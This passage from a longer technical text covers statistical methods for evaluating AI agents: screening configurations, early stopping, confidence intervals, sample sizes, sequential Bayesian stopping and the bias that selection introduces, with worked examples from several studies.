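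When a run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order, the estimates agreed with the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Agents sometimes reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strong natural order, so they expect the error to be larger in open-ended work such as debugging a large program.

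Phuong and colleagues had another method for agents that couldn't get past a milestone. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and an expert goes through them from most to least likely and picks the first that seems useful. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimate of p by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even the top choice halves the estimate, so an agent that needed no real help over ten steps would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found little relation between these estimates and the measured success rates.

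A configuration is worth advancing to repeated trials if it reaches a milestone or succeeds with a little expert help during screening. A low calculated probability of success (p) is a poor reason to drop a configuration, because both methods of calculating p tend to underestimate it.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

Evaluators can also shorten screening by stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step bug-fixing run in which the agent made its only change to the program, a correct one, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

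The EarlyEval method uses earlier runs of other agents on the same benchmark to learn when a run's result can be predicted before it ends. One statistical model predicts success and another predicts failure. After each step, both make predictions from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results, as well as how closely the agent's work matches the known solution, if there is one. When either model is confident enough, the software stops the run and records the predicted result.

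Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 recorded runs, always predicting results for an agent left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence threshold of 0.95, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted the results of 95% of those correctly. This cut the number of steps by 26% and changed an agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 cut steps by 63% but changed scores by 4.1 points on average.

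A wrongly predicted failure can eliminate a capable configuration for good, while a wrongly predicted success does little harm in a screen because full runs in the repeated trials will expose the mistake. On SWE-bench Verified at the 0.95 threshold, 3.3% of the runs that EarlyEval stopped as failures would have succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, at a threshold of 0.90 and with a model absent from its training data, the figure was 10.6%.

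Those lost successes were only 2% of all the Terminal-Bench runs, so they hardly affect an average score. They could matter much more for a weak configuration, especially if its successful runs often start badly. If early stopping cuts off a third of the successes of an agent with p = 0.1, its chance of passing a three-trial screen falls from 27% to 19%. A screen should therefore require more confidence to predict failure than to predict success.

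The method also needs a set of past runs, so it doesn't work on a new benchmark. Shi and colleagues intend it for repeated testing during development and recommend full runs for published scores.

### Checking what the screen dropped

Evaluators can estimate what a screen missed by retesting a random sample of the configurations it dropped. In the 100-configuration example, the three-trial screen drops about 83, of which about 23 are capable. The evaluator might pick 20 of the 83 at random and run each ten more times, for a total of 200 trials. Between three and four of the 20 should succeed at least once.

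If four succeed, the best estimate is that 20% of the dropped configurations, or about 17, would succeed within ten trials. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 36. The estimate also leaves out weak configurations that would fail all ten retests, which is why 17 is lower than the true 23. Even from this rough result, the evaluator would learn that the screen had missed about as many capable configurations as it kept. If none of the 20 succeeded, the share would be at most 14%, or about 11 configurations, by the upper bound from the previous section.

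The sample of dropped configurations has to be random. Retesting only those that looked most promising may find more successes, but the evaluator can't extrapolate from the result to the rest.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* offers a partial real-world check, though on tasks rather than configurations. The original agent failed 34 screening tasks in all six runs. Modified versions of the agent solved six of those tasks at least once in 18 further runs, so dropping every task with six straight failures would have removed those six. The changes to the agent may explain some of the successes, so this is weaker evidence than a retest of the same agent.

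Another safeguard is to try improving a configuration before dropping it. The traces often contain clues about what to fix. In one design from the Gemma study, a lead agent passed each task to a second agent that wrote the code. If the second agent stopped after a badly formed command, the lead agent submitted an empty repair. The next version could restart the second agent instead.

A design can also score poorly early on and do well later. In the study's third attempt to improve its small agent, the first two builds solved 2 and 3 of 16 tasks, while the original solved 4. A rule that dropped any build scoring below the original would have ended the attempt there. A rebuilt version later led its screen by 5.2 points and came closer than any other to passing the final test.

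The evaluator should limit attempts to improve a configuration, because each new prompt also adds trials. If the evaluator tries five prompts with three trials each, an agent with a success rate of p = 0.1 per trial has a 79% chance of at least one success, even if none of the prompts helps. Every configuration should get the same number of improvement attempts, on practice tasks outside the screen. A changed version is a new configuration and should go through the screen from the start.

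### Setting the error rates of both phases together

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a new drug in a large trial. In *Optimal two-stage designs for phase II clinical trials* (1989), Richard Simon of the US National Cancer Institute showed how to stop testing a weak drug early while controlling the error rates of the whole procedure. Cancer researchers still use his designs widely.

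*Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* describes the method. Researchers choose a response rate p₀ that is too low to be of interest and a higher rate p₁ that would justify further study. They also limit the probability of accepting a drug whose true rate is p₀ and of rejecting one whose true rate is p₁. They then treat n₁ patients and stop if r₁ or fewer respond. Otherwise they continue to a total of n patients and accept the drug only if more than r of them respond.

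For p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.3, one suitable design treats ten patients and stops if no more than one responds. Otherwise, it continues to 29 patients in total and passes the drug if at least six respond. If the drug's true response rate is 10%, it passes 4.7% of the time, and the trial needs only 15 patients on average. If the true rate is 30%, the drug fails 19.5% of the time.

Most of those wrongful rejections come from the first stage, which stops the better drug 14.9% of the time. This is common in the design Simon called optimal, which minimizes the average number of patients when the drug is weak. Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, object that its chance of wrongly stopping after the first stage is often undesirably high. Simon's alternative, the minimax design, minimizes the maximum number of patients, but it often treats a large share of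 them in the first stage, so stopping early saves less.

Agent evaluators can use the same approach, but they may need a much lower p₁. A 10% success rate may be of little interest in a drug but dangerous in an agent that breaks into servers. In the earlier example, a configuration with p = 0.1 has a 27% chance of passing three screening trials and a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten retests. Its chance of doing both is only 18%, so the full procedure misses 82% of such configurations, which neither phase's error rate shows on its own.

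Reducing the miss rate to 20% takes 22 trials per phase if a success is still required in each phase, or as few as 16 trials in total if a success in either phase is enough. Simon's designs similarly count responses from both stages, although including screening results in the final success rate can bias it. Screening 100 configurations with 22 trials each takes 2,200 trials before the second phase begins. An evaluator who can't run that many should state a higher minimum p that the procedure can reliably detect.

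## How many repeated trials to run, and when to stop

The number of repeated trials each configuration needs after passing the screen depends on what the trials are for. Ten may be enough to show that an agent can sometimes break into a server, but far too few to tell how often it does, or whether another agent does it more often.

### One success, an estimate or a comparison

If the aim is only to see one success, the number of trials depends on the smallest per-trial success probability, p, that would matter, as in the screening phase. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 29 trials at p = 0.1, 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01. An evaluator who wants a second success, in case the first came from a grading error, needs 46 trials at p = 0.1 for the same 95% chance.

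An estimate of how often a configuration succeeds needs an interval around the observed share of successes. The textbook interval, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few trials. For one success in ten, it runs from −9% to 29%. For no successes in ten, it has no width, which would mean that ten failures prove the true success rate is zero.

The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every value of p for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of p. If p̂ is the observed share in n trials and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

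[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For one success in ten, this gives 2% to 40%. The table shows how the interval narrows when 30% of trials succeed.

| Successes | Wilson 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 120 of 400 | 26% to 35% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a success rate takes about four times as many trials. The calculation should include only trials from the second phase, because the screening phase favors configurations that got lucky during screening.

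Comparing two configurations takes more trials still. Suppose agent A succeeds in 15 of 50 trials and agent B in 22 of 50, a lead of 14 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50) = 0.096

The 95% interval for B's lead therefore runs from −5 to 33 points, and A could still be the better agent. To plan a comparison, the evaluator can start from the two success rates worth telling apart, p₁ and p₂. The number of trials for each agent is roughly

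n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. Telling a 30% success rate from a 44% one takes about 180 trials of each agent, and telling it from a 40% one takes about 350. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation, called power analysis, to decide how many times to run a benchmark.

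### Averages over many tasks

A benchmark average varies because the same task can turn out differently on another run, and because a different selection of tasks would have been easier or harder. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty, because more trials per task reduce only the variation between runs.

Let V be the variance of p between tasks and W the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single trial's result. With m tasks and k trials of each, the standard error of the average is

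√[(V + W/k) / m]

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent's probability p of solving a task averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks. Then V, the variance of p between tasks, is 0.09, and W, the average variance between trials of the same task, is 0.16. Both add to the uncertainty in the agent's average score if the tasks stand for a wider class of problems, such as software bugs in general, but only W does if the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks.

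| Trials per task | Standard error, tasks as a sample | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |

For the wider class, no number of repeats can bring the error below 3 points, and adding tasks would help more. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variation due to differences between tasks. Here it is V/(V + W), or 36%. In repeated runs of the question sets GAIA and FRAMES, stability varied with task difficulty and model ability, so a number of trials that suits one model may be wrong for another.

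An international group of government institutes studied how the number of attempts affects the results (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). They ran two open models, labeled E and F, ten times on each of 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, both benchmarks of hacking skills. They then used those ten attempts to estimate what other numbers of attempts would have given. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so they concluded that ten attempts were not much better than five.

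That conclusion applies only to the average. Going from five attempts to ten should cut the part of the standard error that comes from run-to-run variation by 29%. If their measure of uncertainty also included differences between tasks, it would level off much sooner, as in the middle column of the table. UK AISI's summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*, acknowledges that the tests had limited statistical power and covered few models. The models are also older than the report's date suggests, since the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) described the runs as finished in July 2025.

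For individual tasks, running ten attempts instead of five can matter a lot. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and 65% in ten. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider reporting at-least-once rates.

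When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. The same tasks are usually hard for both, so this cancels out much of the variation between tasks. Suppose two agents each run the 100 tasks above ten times. If their scores are treated as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the gap between their success rates has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks, the paired comparison reduces this to 2.0 points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka take their approximations from Evan Miller's 2024 guide to statistics for language-model evaluations, which covers paired comparisons and how to plan sample sizes.

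### Keeping trials independent

All of these calculations assume independent trials. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that correlated errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, even when the estimate is still usable. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 trials in five batches of ten, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2 because they share a server. The usual formula for clustered data divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 50 trials carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

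Many agents keep notes between sessions, so resetting the environment between trials may not be enough. If notes from the third trial are available in the fourth, the agent is no longer attempting the same task, and its chance of success may rise as the test goes on. The evaluator should switch this memory off or erase it between trials, unless the test is meant to measure learning.

Some test software saves a model's output and reuses it when an identical request comes in. This saves money during development, but in a repeated-trial phase it can turn ten trials into one trial copied ten times. The problem is easy to miss, though identical transcripts are a warning sign.

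The model, the harness and the grader should stay the same throughout. If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the evaluator can request one by its full name, because a general name may later point to a newer version. Changes on the provider's servers are still possible, so it helps to record the time of every trial and compare early results with late ones.

Trials should also run in random order. If agent A runs on Monday and agent B on Tuesday, a slow server on Tuesday will look like a weakness in agent B. Mixing the trials spreads such faults over both agents. Random order matters even more when early results determine how long testing continues, because a run of easy tasks at the start could end the test too soon.

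### Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator may not want to fix the number of trials in advance. If the first 30 trials all succeed, another 70 will add little. But stopping when the results seem clear makes the usual statistics unreliable. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals assume the evaluator chose the sample size beforehand. If an evaluator compares two identical agents and tests for a difference at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, the chance of finding one at least once is about 14%.

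Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, which states how plausible each value of p is before any trials, and update it after every result. A *credible interval* is a range that contains p with a stated probability, given the prior and the results. Checking the results early doesn't change the update, so the evaluator can check as often as needed. The interval still depends on the prior and on the statistical model's assumptions.

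*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses this approach in optstop, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute. The program estimates success on each task and on a group of tasks, such as all the tasks one model attempts in a benchmark. The group estimate uses results from the other tasks to inform the estimates for tasks with few trials.

By default, optstop uses 97% credible intervals and stops when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chooses. A width of 5 percentage points means the estimate is good to about 2.5 points either way. In a test with three benchmarks and 1,500 planned runs, reaching this width took 608 runs, while reaching a width of 20 points took 117.

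Some intervals narrow so slowly that reaching the target width would take an impractical number of trials. For these cases, optstop has a *stabilization rule*, which fits a line through the most recent widths and stops the test when the line is almost flat, unless the narrowing is speeding up again. A test that ends this way may have missed its target, so the evaluator should report the final width.

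When an agent fails many trials in a row, the interval around its very low estimated success rate narrows quickly, and the test could stop just before a rare success. If the estimate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of 5 percentage points, the actual interval has to be narrower than 1 point. The stabilization rule also becomes five times stricter.

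Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, a 0–10 rating and a continuous score) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions or writing tasks, each run ten times. The models completed every run, and the program recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by 0.006 on average, and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

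These savings may not apply to agents, because the tests used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and writing tasks, with no long sequences of actions. Agent trials usually end in a pass or a fail, and the savings for pass-or-fail scores were 59% to 84%.

An accurate average can also hide rare abilities. In the low-scoring pass-or-fail setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of 200 mathematics problems. The program would have stopped after 318 runs, or about 1.6 per problem. That was enough to estimate the average, but if the model had a 10% chance of solving a particular problem on each run, two runs would both fail 81% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks an agent can sometimes do needs to set a minimum number of trials for each task, regardless of the group average.

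None of the nine settings used the safeguard for low success rates, because even the lowest success rate was well above 1%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data. In one case with a true success rate of 0.65%, the program without the safeguard stopped after 120 of 2,000 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard's factor of five, it ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 trials and improved the estimate only slightly.

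But this experiment switched the safeguard on below 10%, while the program's default is 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% lies between the two, so with the default setting the safeguard might not have switched on at that point, and the test could have stopped at 120 trials. An evaluator looking for rare successes should raise the threshold and check the settings on simulated data first.

The program's model for pass-or-fail scores assumes that every task has a success rate of at least 0.25%, so it can't represent a task that the agent always fails. The stopping rule guarantees a narrow interval, but that interval may miss the true average more often than intended. In simulations where success rates varied moderately between tasks, intervals meant to contain the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

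### Finding the best configuration or every capable one

Adaptive methods can also decide which configuration to test next, and many are designed to find the single best one. *Successive halving* gives every configuration a few trials, drops the worse half, doubles the number of trials for the rest and repeats. With 16 configurations, the evaluator might run five trials of each, then ten more of the best eight, 20 more of the best four and 40 more of the last two, for a total of 320 trials. The two finalists get 75 trials each, but the eight configurations dropped in the first round get only five. If one of those failed all five, its success rate could still be as high as 45%.

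*Gittins indices* take costs into account. A candidate's index is the score an available alternative would need before it was no longer worth paying to test the candidate further. The index is higher if the candidate looks good, its score is uncertain or its trials are cheap. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) describes a method that always tests the candidate with the highest index and stops when that candidate has already completed the benchmark. On sets of questions and instructions, the method often found a candidate close to the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. The stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10% of the full cost.

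These methods suit a company choosing a model for a product. They save money by collecting little information about the options that perform worse. In a dangerous-capability test, configurations with lower success rates matter too, because an agent that breaks into one server half the time and another a tenth of the time is a threat to both. The evaluator therefore needs to find every configuration whose success probability p exceeds some threshold.

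Kher and colleagues calculate the probability that each task's success rate, p, is above a threshold. They then run the task whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many tasks are above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and every value of p is equally plausible at the start. A task with three successes in ten trials has a 98% probability of being above the threshold, so another trial would change little. A task with no successes in ten trials still has a 31% probability, so it gets the next trial. A search for the task with the highest success rate would favor the one with three successes.

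In experiments on GAIA and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than giving every task the same number. It saved no runs on JailbreakBench, where the aim was to count the harmful requests that a model refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all the requests, and confirming a refusal rate above 95% took many runs for each. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of runs.

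Kher and colleagues tried only thresholds between 50% and 95%, far above the success rates that matter in many tests of dangerous capabilities. A low threshold limits the possible savings, because ruling out p = 0.01 takes about 300 straight failures for each configuration, whatever order the trials run in. If the question is only whether any configuration can carry out a particular attack, one genuine success answers it, and a search for the best configuration may be enough. But when every configuration has p near 0.01, nearly all the early results will be failures, which provide almost no information to guide the search.

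Choosing trials adaptively can also distort a comparison of two systems, because each system may end up with a different mix of tasks. Kher and colleagues avoid this by choosing tasks jointly and running both systems on each one. In a simulation where each system got only half as many runs as there were tasks, they identified the better system 84% of the time, versus 73% when they took the tasks in order.

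### The trap in stopping at the first success

Many evaluators use the simpler rule of trying each configuration up to three times and stopping as soon as it succeeds. Because later trials can't undo a success, this gives the same at-least-once rate as running all three trials, with fewer trials overall. Calculating the mean success rate from the same data is harder.

Suppose every configuration has p = 0.2. One in five succeeds on the first trial and records a success share of 100%. Another 16% succeed on the second trial and record 50%, 12.8% succeed on the third and record 33%, and the remaining 51.2% record zero. The average share is

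0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 1/2 + 0.128 × 1/3 = 0.32

The result is 32%, although the true rate is 20%. Lucky configurations stop while their share is high, before later failures can lower it.

Dividing all successes by all trials removes the error in this case. For 1,000 configurations, the expected totals are 488 successes and 2,440 trials, which gives exactly 20%. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) uses this pooled rate for 19 questions that every model answers in every run, and notes that the formula extends to unequal numbers of trials. Pooling gives the same answer as averaging when the numbers of trials are equal, but it can introduce a different error when they are unequal and p varies between configurations.

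Suppose half the configurations have p = 0.4 and the other half can never succeed. The average p is still 20%. Configurations that can succeed use 1.96 trials each on average, while those that can't always use three. The latter therefore account for about 60% of the trials, and the pooled rate drops to 16%.

| Configurations | True average p | Average of each one's share | All successes divided by all trials |
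|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.2 | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Half have p = 0.4, half have p = 0 | 20% | 28% | 16% |

The pooled rate is the share of all trials run that succeeded. It is useful for working out the test's cost per success, but it isn't the chance that a typical configuration succeeds on one try.

The simplest remedy is to give every configuration the same number of trials, even after a success. If the evaluator has already stopped at the first success, the first trials alone still give an unbiased estimate of the average, because every configuration had exactly one, but this discards the later trials. A statistical model that gives each configuration its own p, as optstop does, can use all the trials. Its estimate depends on how well it describes the spread of p, which is hard to check with at most three trials per configuration.

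## How the screen distorts the final figure

A configuration passes the screening phase partly because it is capable and partly because it was lucky. When evaluators retest it, it is just as capable but usually less lucky, so its success rate tends to fall. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Unlike the bias from stopping at the first success, it occurs even when every configuration gets the same number of trials.

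### Why survivors do worse on the retest

In the earlier example with 100 configurations, a one-trial screen advances three of the 30 weak ones (p = 0.1) and six of the 10 strong ones (p = 0.6) on average. Their success rate in the screen is 100%, because only a success gets a configuration through. On the retest, their expected rate is

(3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.6) / 9 = 0.43

The nine configurations haven't changed. The three weak survivors succeeded in the screen by chance, and the 27 weak configurations that failed it are just as good.

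With ten retests each, the nine survivors succeed in 39 of 90 trials on average, or 43%. An evaluator who adds the nine screening successes gets 48 of 99, or 48%. Pooling *s* screening trials with *n* retests keeps s/(s + n) of the gap between the screening rate and the true rate. Here the gap is 57 percentage points and the fraction is 1/11, so the pooled figure is about five points too high.

The error is larger for the weak survivors. Each has one screening success and averages one success in ten retests, so its pooled rate averages 2 in 11, or 18%, nearly double the true 10%. A strong survivor's pooled rate averages 7 in 11, or 64%, close to the true 60%.

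A longer screen depends less on luck, but it also changes which configurations survive:

| Screening trials each | Survivors | Their rate in the screen | Their rate in ten retests | Both phases pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 100% | 43% | 48% |
| 3 | 17.5 | 51% | 37% | 40% |
| 10 | 29.5 | 30% | 27% | 29% |

The retest rate falls from 43% to 27% because the longer screen lets more weak configurations through. Two evaluators could therefore test the same 100 configurations, use only fresh trials, and still report very different rates, with the lower rate coming from the evaluator who screened more thoroughly.

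### What each figure measures

The 43% estimates how often configurations that pass this screen will succeed. The nine survivors succeeded in 48% of all their trials, but that figure describes the test and doesn't predict future results. A configuration picked at random from all 100 would succeed 9% of the time. The screen estimates this rate without bias, since it produces nine successes in 100 trials on average.

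A report that agents "succeeded in 43% of trials" is misleading if it doesn't mention the other 91 configurations, because readers will probably take 43% as the rate for everything tested. That is nearly five times too high. The overall rate of 9% can also mislead, because it depends on which configurations the evaluator chose to test. Adding another 100 configurations that always fail would halve it without making any agent less capable. A report should give both the success rate among configurations that passed screening and the number of configurations tried.

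Recording the dropped configurations as zeros causes the opposite error. These 91 configurations include 27 weak and four strong ones, and their average p is 5.6%. Counting them all as zero would lower the average for the full list from 9% to 3.9%. Recording them as "no success in one trial" is accurate and shows how little the screen ruled out, since a single failure is compatible with any p up to 95%.

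In this example, a full account would be that nine of 100 configurations succeeded in a single screening trial, those nine then succeeded in 39 of 90 fresh trials, and the other 91 each failed their only trial.

A genuine screening success supports the claim that a configuration succeeded at least once, even if every retest fails, but it shouldn't count toward a rate. If it did, all nine survivors would have at least one success in 11 trials, because the screen guarantees it. In the ten fresh trials alone, about eight of the nine would succeed at least once.

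Retests also tend to overstate the winner's success rate when the evaluator uses them to pick the winner. Suppose the six strong survivors each have a true success rate of 60%, and the evaluator gives each one ten retests and reports only the best result. That result will average 79%. An unbiased figure for the winner requires another round of trials.

### How screening results held up

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* retested the versions of its small Gemma agent that led the three screens described earlier. It ran each one against the original on tasks that no screen had used, four times per task.

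| Attempt | Versions screened | Lead in the screen | Gain on new tasks | Runs per agent on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 288 |
| Second | 2 | +1.0 point | −0.39 points | 512 |
| Third | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points | 512 |

Two of the leads disappeared and most of the third remained, but none of the versions passed. The rule required a gain of at least 3.45 points, with at most a 2.5% probability that chance alone would produce a gain that large. For the third version, that probability was 4%.

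The calculation is used to judge whether the gain would extend to other software projects, and most of this gain came from three. On the 128 tasks, the third version succeeded in 21 more runs than the original, a difference 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from run-to-run variation, so it is probably better on those tasks. Failing the test also doesn't show that a version has no effect. Before the third test, the study estimated that a test of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time.

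The study also estimated that, if every version were as good as the original, luck alone would give the best of five an average lead of 2.4 points and the best of two an average lead of 1.2. In that case, leads at least as large as the three observed would occur 9%, 59% and 10% of the time.

All five versions beat the original in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all compared with the same result. The original succeeded in 19 of 96 runs in that screen, compared with 21 and 20 in the other two, and its lower score raised all five leads. These estimates are rough because they were made after the results were known, with only six runs of the original per task. The change of tasks may also explain part of the drop from screen to retest.

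Regression to the mean can also raise a score. In an earlier experiment in the study, with a larger Gemma model, tasks were chosen with past results in view and repeated on different hardware. One agent solved 14 of 24 tasks, down from 17. Another solved six of ten tasks chosen as a hard mix, up from three. The samples are small and the change in hardware may have affected the results, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern.

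Evaluators can also screen the steps within a single run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from successive points in its failed runs to find where its chance of success dropped. They made eight restarts at each checkpoint, narrowed down where the largest drops occurred, and then raised the total to 32 restarts at each end of the largest drop.

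Those 32 restarts include the first eight from the screen, so a quarter of any error caused by luck in the screen remains in the final estimate. If the screen shows a fall of 50 percentage points where the true fall is 30, the pooled estimate will average 35. Even with those eight included, the fall that had received the extra restarts shrank in 34 of the 47 failed runs, and a different fall became the largest.

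Another experiment by Shen and colleagues used fresh runs to measure regression toward the mean. They looked for points where starting over seemed at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing the run. They estimated the success rate of a fresh start from eight earlier runs of the same task, then tested the estimate with eight new runs for each of 30 such points. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

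For 13 of the 30, the chosen point was the start of the run, where continuing and starting over are the same thing, so the apparent advantage could only be luck. The prediction for these 13 averaged 45%, but the new runs succeeded only 26% of the time. For the other 17, where the agent may really have damaged its chances, the new runs succeeded 49% of the time, slightly more than predicted. The 13 cases come from only seven tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 13 separate cases would be.

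### Leads that make the next test too small

Evaluators often use the lead from one test to decide how many trials the next one needs. If the lead is inflated, the next test will be too small. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored each program by its chance of ranking a late flight above a punctual one. They then calculated how many runs it would take to detect the differences they had observed:

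| Comparison | Observed difference in score | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller one | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Widest gap between two agents on the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Widest gap between two agents on the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

They warn that gaps chosen after seeing the data tend to look larger than they are. The number of runs needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so if the true gap on the smaller model is half the observed one, the comparison needs about 450 runs instead of 113. For a comparison fixed in advance, they recommend planning enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

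Some gains shrink for reasons other than a lucky screen. The agents developed their programs on flights from 2006. The programs beat the starting version by an average of 0.0280 on other flights from that year, but by only 0.0092 on flights from 2007. The larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, which raised the number of runs needed to detect it from 21 to 82. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test the cause. Picking winners can't explain the drop in the average gain, because that average covers all 446 programs that followed the rules. Fresh trials can therefore confirm a gain that doesn't carry over to new conditions.

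Picking the best finished program is less risky than picking the best agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the best of three programs by its score on one set of 2006 flights. On a million other flights, the typical program chosen this way scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. A finished program can be scored precisely and reused unchanged, so little of this advantage was luck. But if the same agent writes another program, the expected score is the agent's average.

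### The cost of leaving out the screening trials

The evaluator leaves out the screening trials only when estimating the survivors' success rates, which come from fresh trials alone. The screening trials are still useful because they provide the average over all 100 configurations and the record of which ones ever succeeded.

Leaving screening trials out of the final figure can add little work. Shen and colleagues needed 331 restarts on average to find where a single run went wrong. Making all 32 restarts at both ends of the largest fall fresh would have added 16, or about 5%. Leaving out the screening trials loses more precision when the screen is long. If each survivor has ten screening trials and ten retests, using only the retests makes the confidence interval about 40% wider.

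Some methods correct for selection and can use both phases. One estimates p by asking how many successes to expect from a configuration that has already passed the screen. If at least one success in s trials is enough to pass, a survivor with *x* successes in total has the estimate that solves

x = np + sp / (1 − (1 − p)^s)

The first term is the expected number of successes in the retests, and the second is the expected number in the screen, given that there was at least one. Suppose a configuration succeeds once in three screening trials and once in ten retests. Its pooled rate is 15%, its fresh rate is 10%, and its corrected estimate is 9%.

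With a one-trial screen, the second term is always 1, so the corrected estimate equals the fresh rate. Every survivor succeeded in its screening trial, so that success can't distinguish one survivor from another, and leaving it out loses no information. With a three-trial screen, the correction adds about as much information as 1.1 extra retests for a weak survivor and 2.2 for a strong one, a small gain compared with ten retests.

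The correction also depends on knowing the exact rule for advancing. The formula doesn't apply if the evaluator kept some configurations because their traces looked promising. It also doesn't apply to the search by Shen and colleagues, because they chose which fall to retest based on results from many checkpoints.

A second method is to model the whole group, as optstop does. Suppose the evaluator knew that the group contained 60 hopeless, 30 weak and 10 strong configurations. A configuration that succeeded in a one-trial screen and then once in ten retests would almost certainly be weak, and its estimated p would be about 10%, compared with 18% from simple pooling. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the mix from the data, including the results of the dropped configurations. Without those results, the model would treat the survivors as typical of a strong group and overestimate their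 success rates.

Fresh trials avoid these assumptions, but a study can run out of fresh tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* tested its second version on 128 tasks, built a third after seeing the result, and tested it on the same tasks. By the end, its experiments had used 479 of the 579 available tasks. Of the remaining 100, 68 came from a single software project, which left too few from other projects for another test that requires gains across several.

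## How the at-least-once criterion changes scores and rankings

Even with fresh trials, evaluators have to choose how to summarize the results, and that choice can matter more than any correction for luck. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran 18 models 20 times each on its 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57% of its trials. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once and 13% of them every time. Its at-least-once rate was the highest of any model, but several others had both a higher mean success rate and a higher every-time rate.

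### Estimating the rate from a limited number of trials

Suppose ten trials of a configuration produce two successes, and the evaluator wants to know the chance of at least one success in five attempts. Imagine writing each result on a card and drawing five of the ten cards. There are 252 possible hands, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the other 196 contain a success. The estimate is 196/252, or 78%. For *n* trials with *c* successes, the same reasoning gives

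1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* credits this estimator to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 in a study of models that write code.

Putting the observed share of successes, c/n, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives a lower score, because it is like putting each card back before drawing the next. The same failure can then be drawn more than once, which makes a hand with no success more likely. With two successes in ten and five draws, the formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

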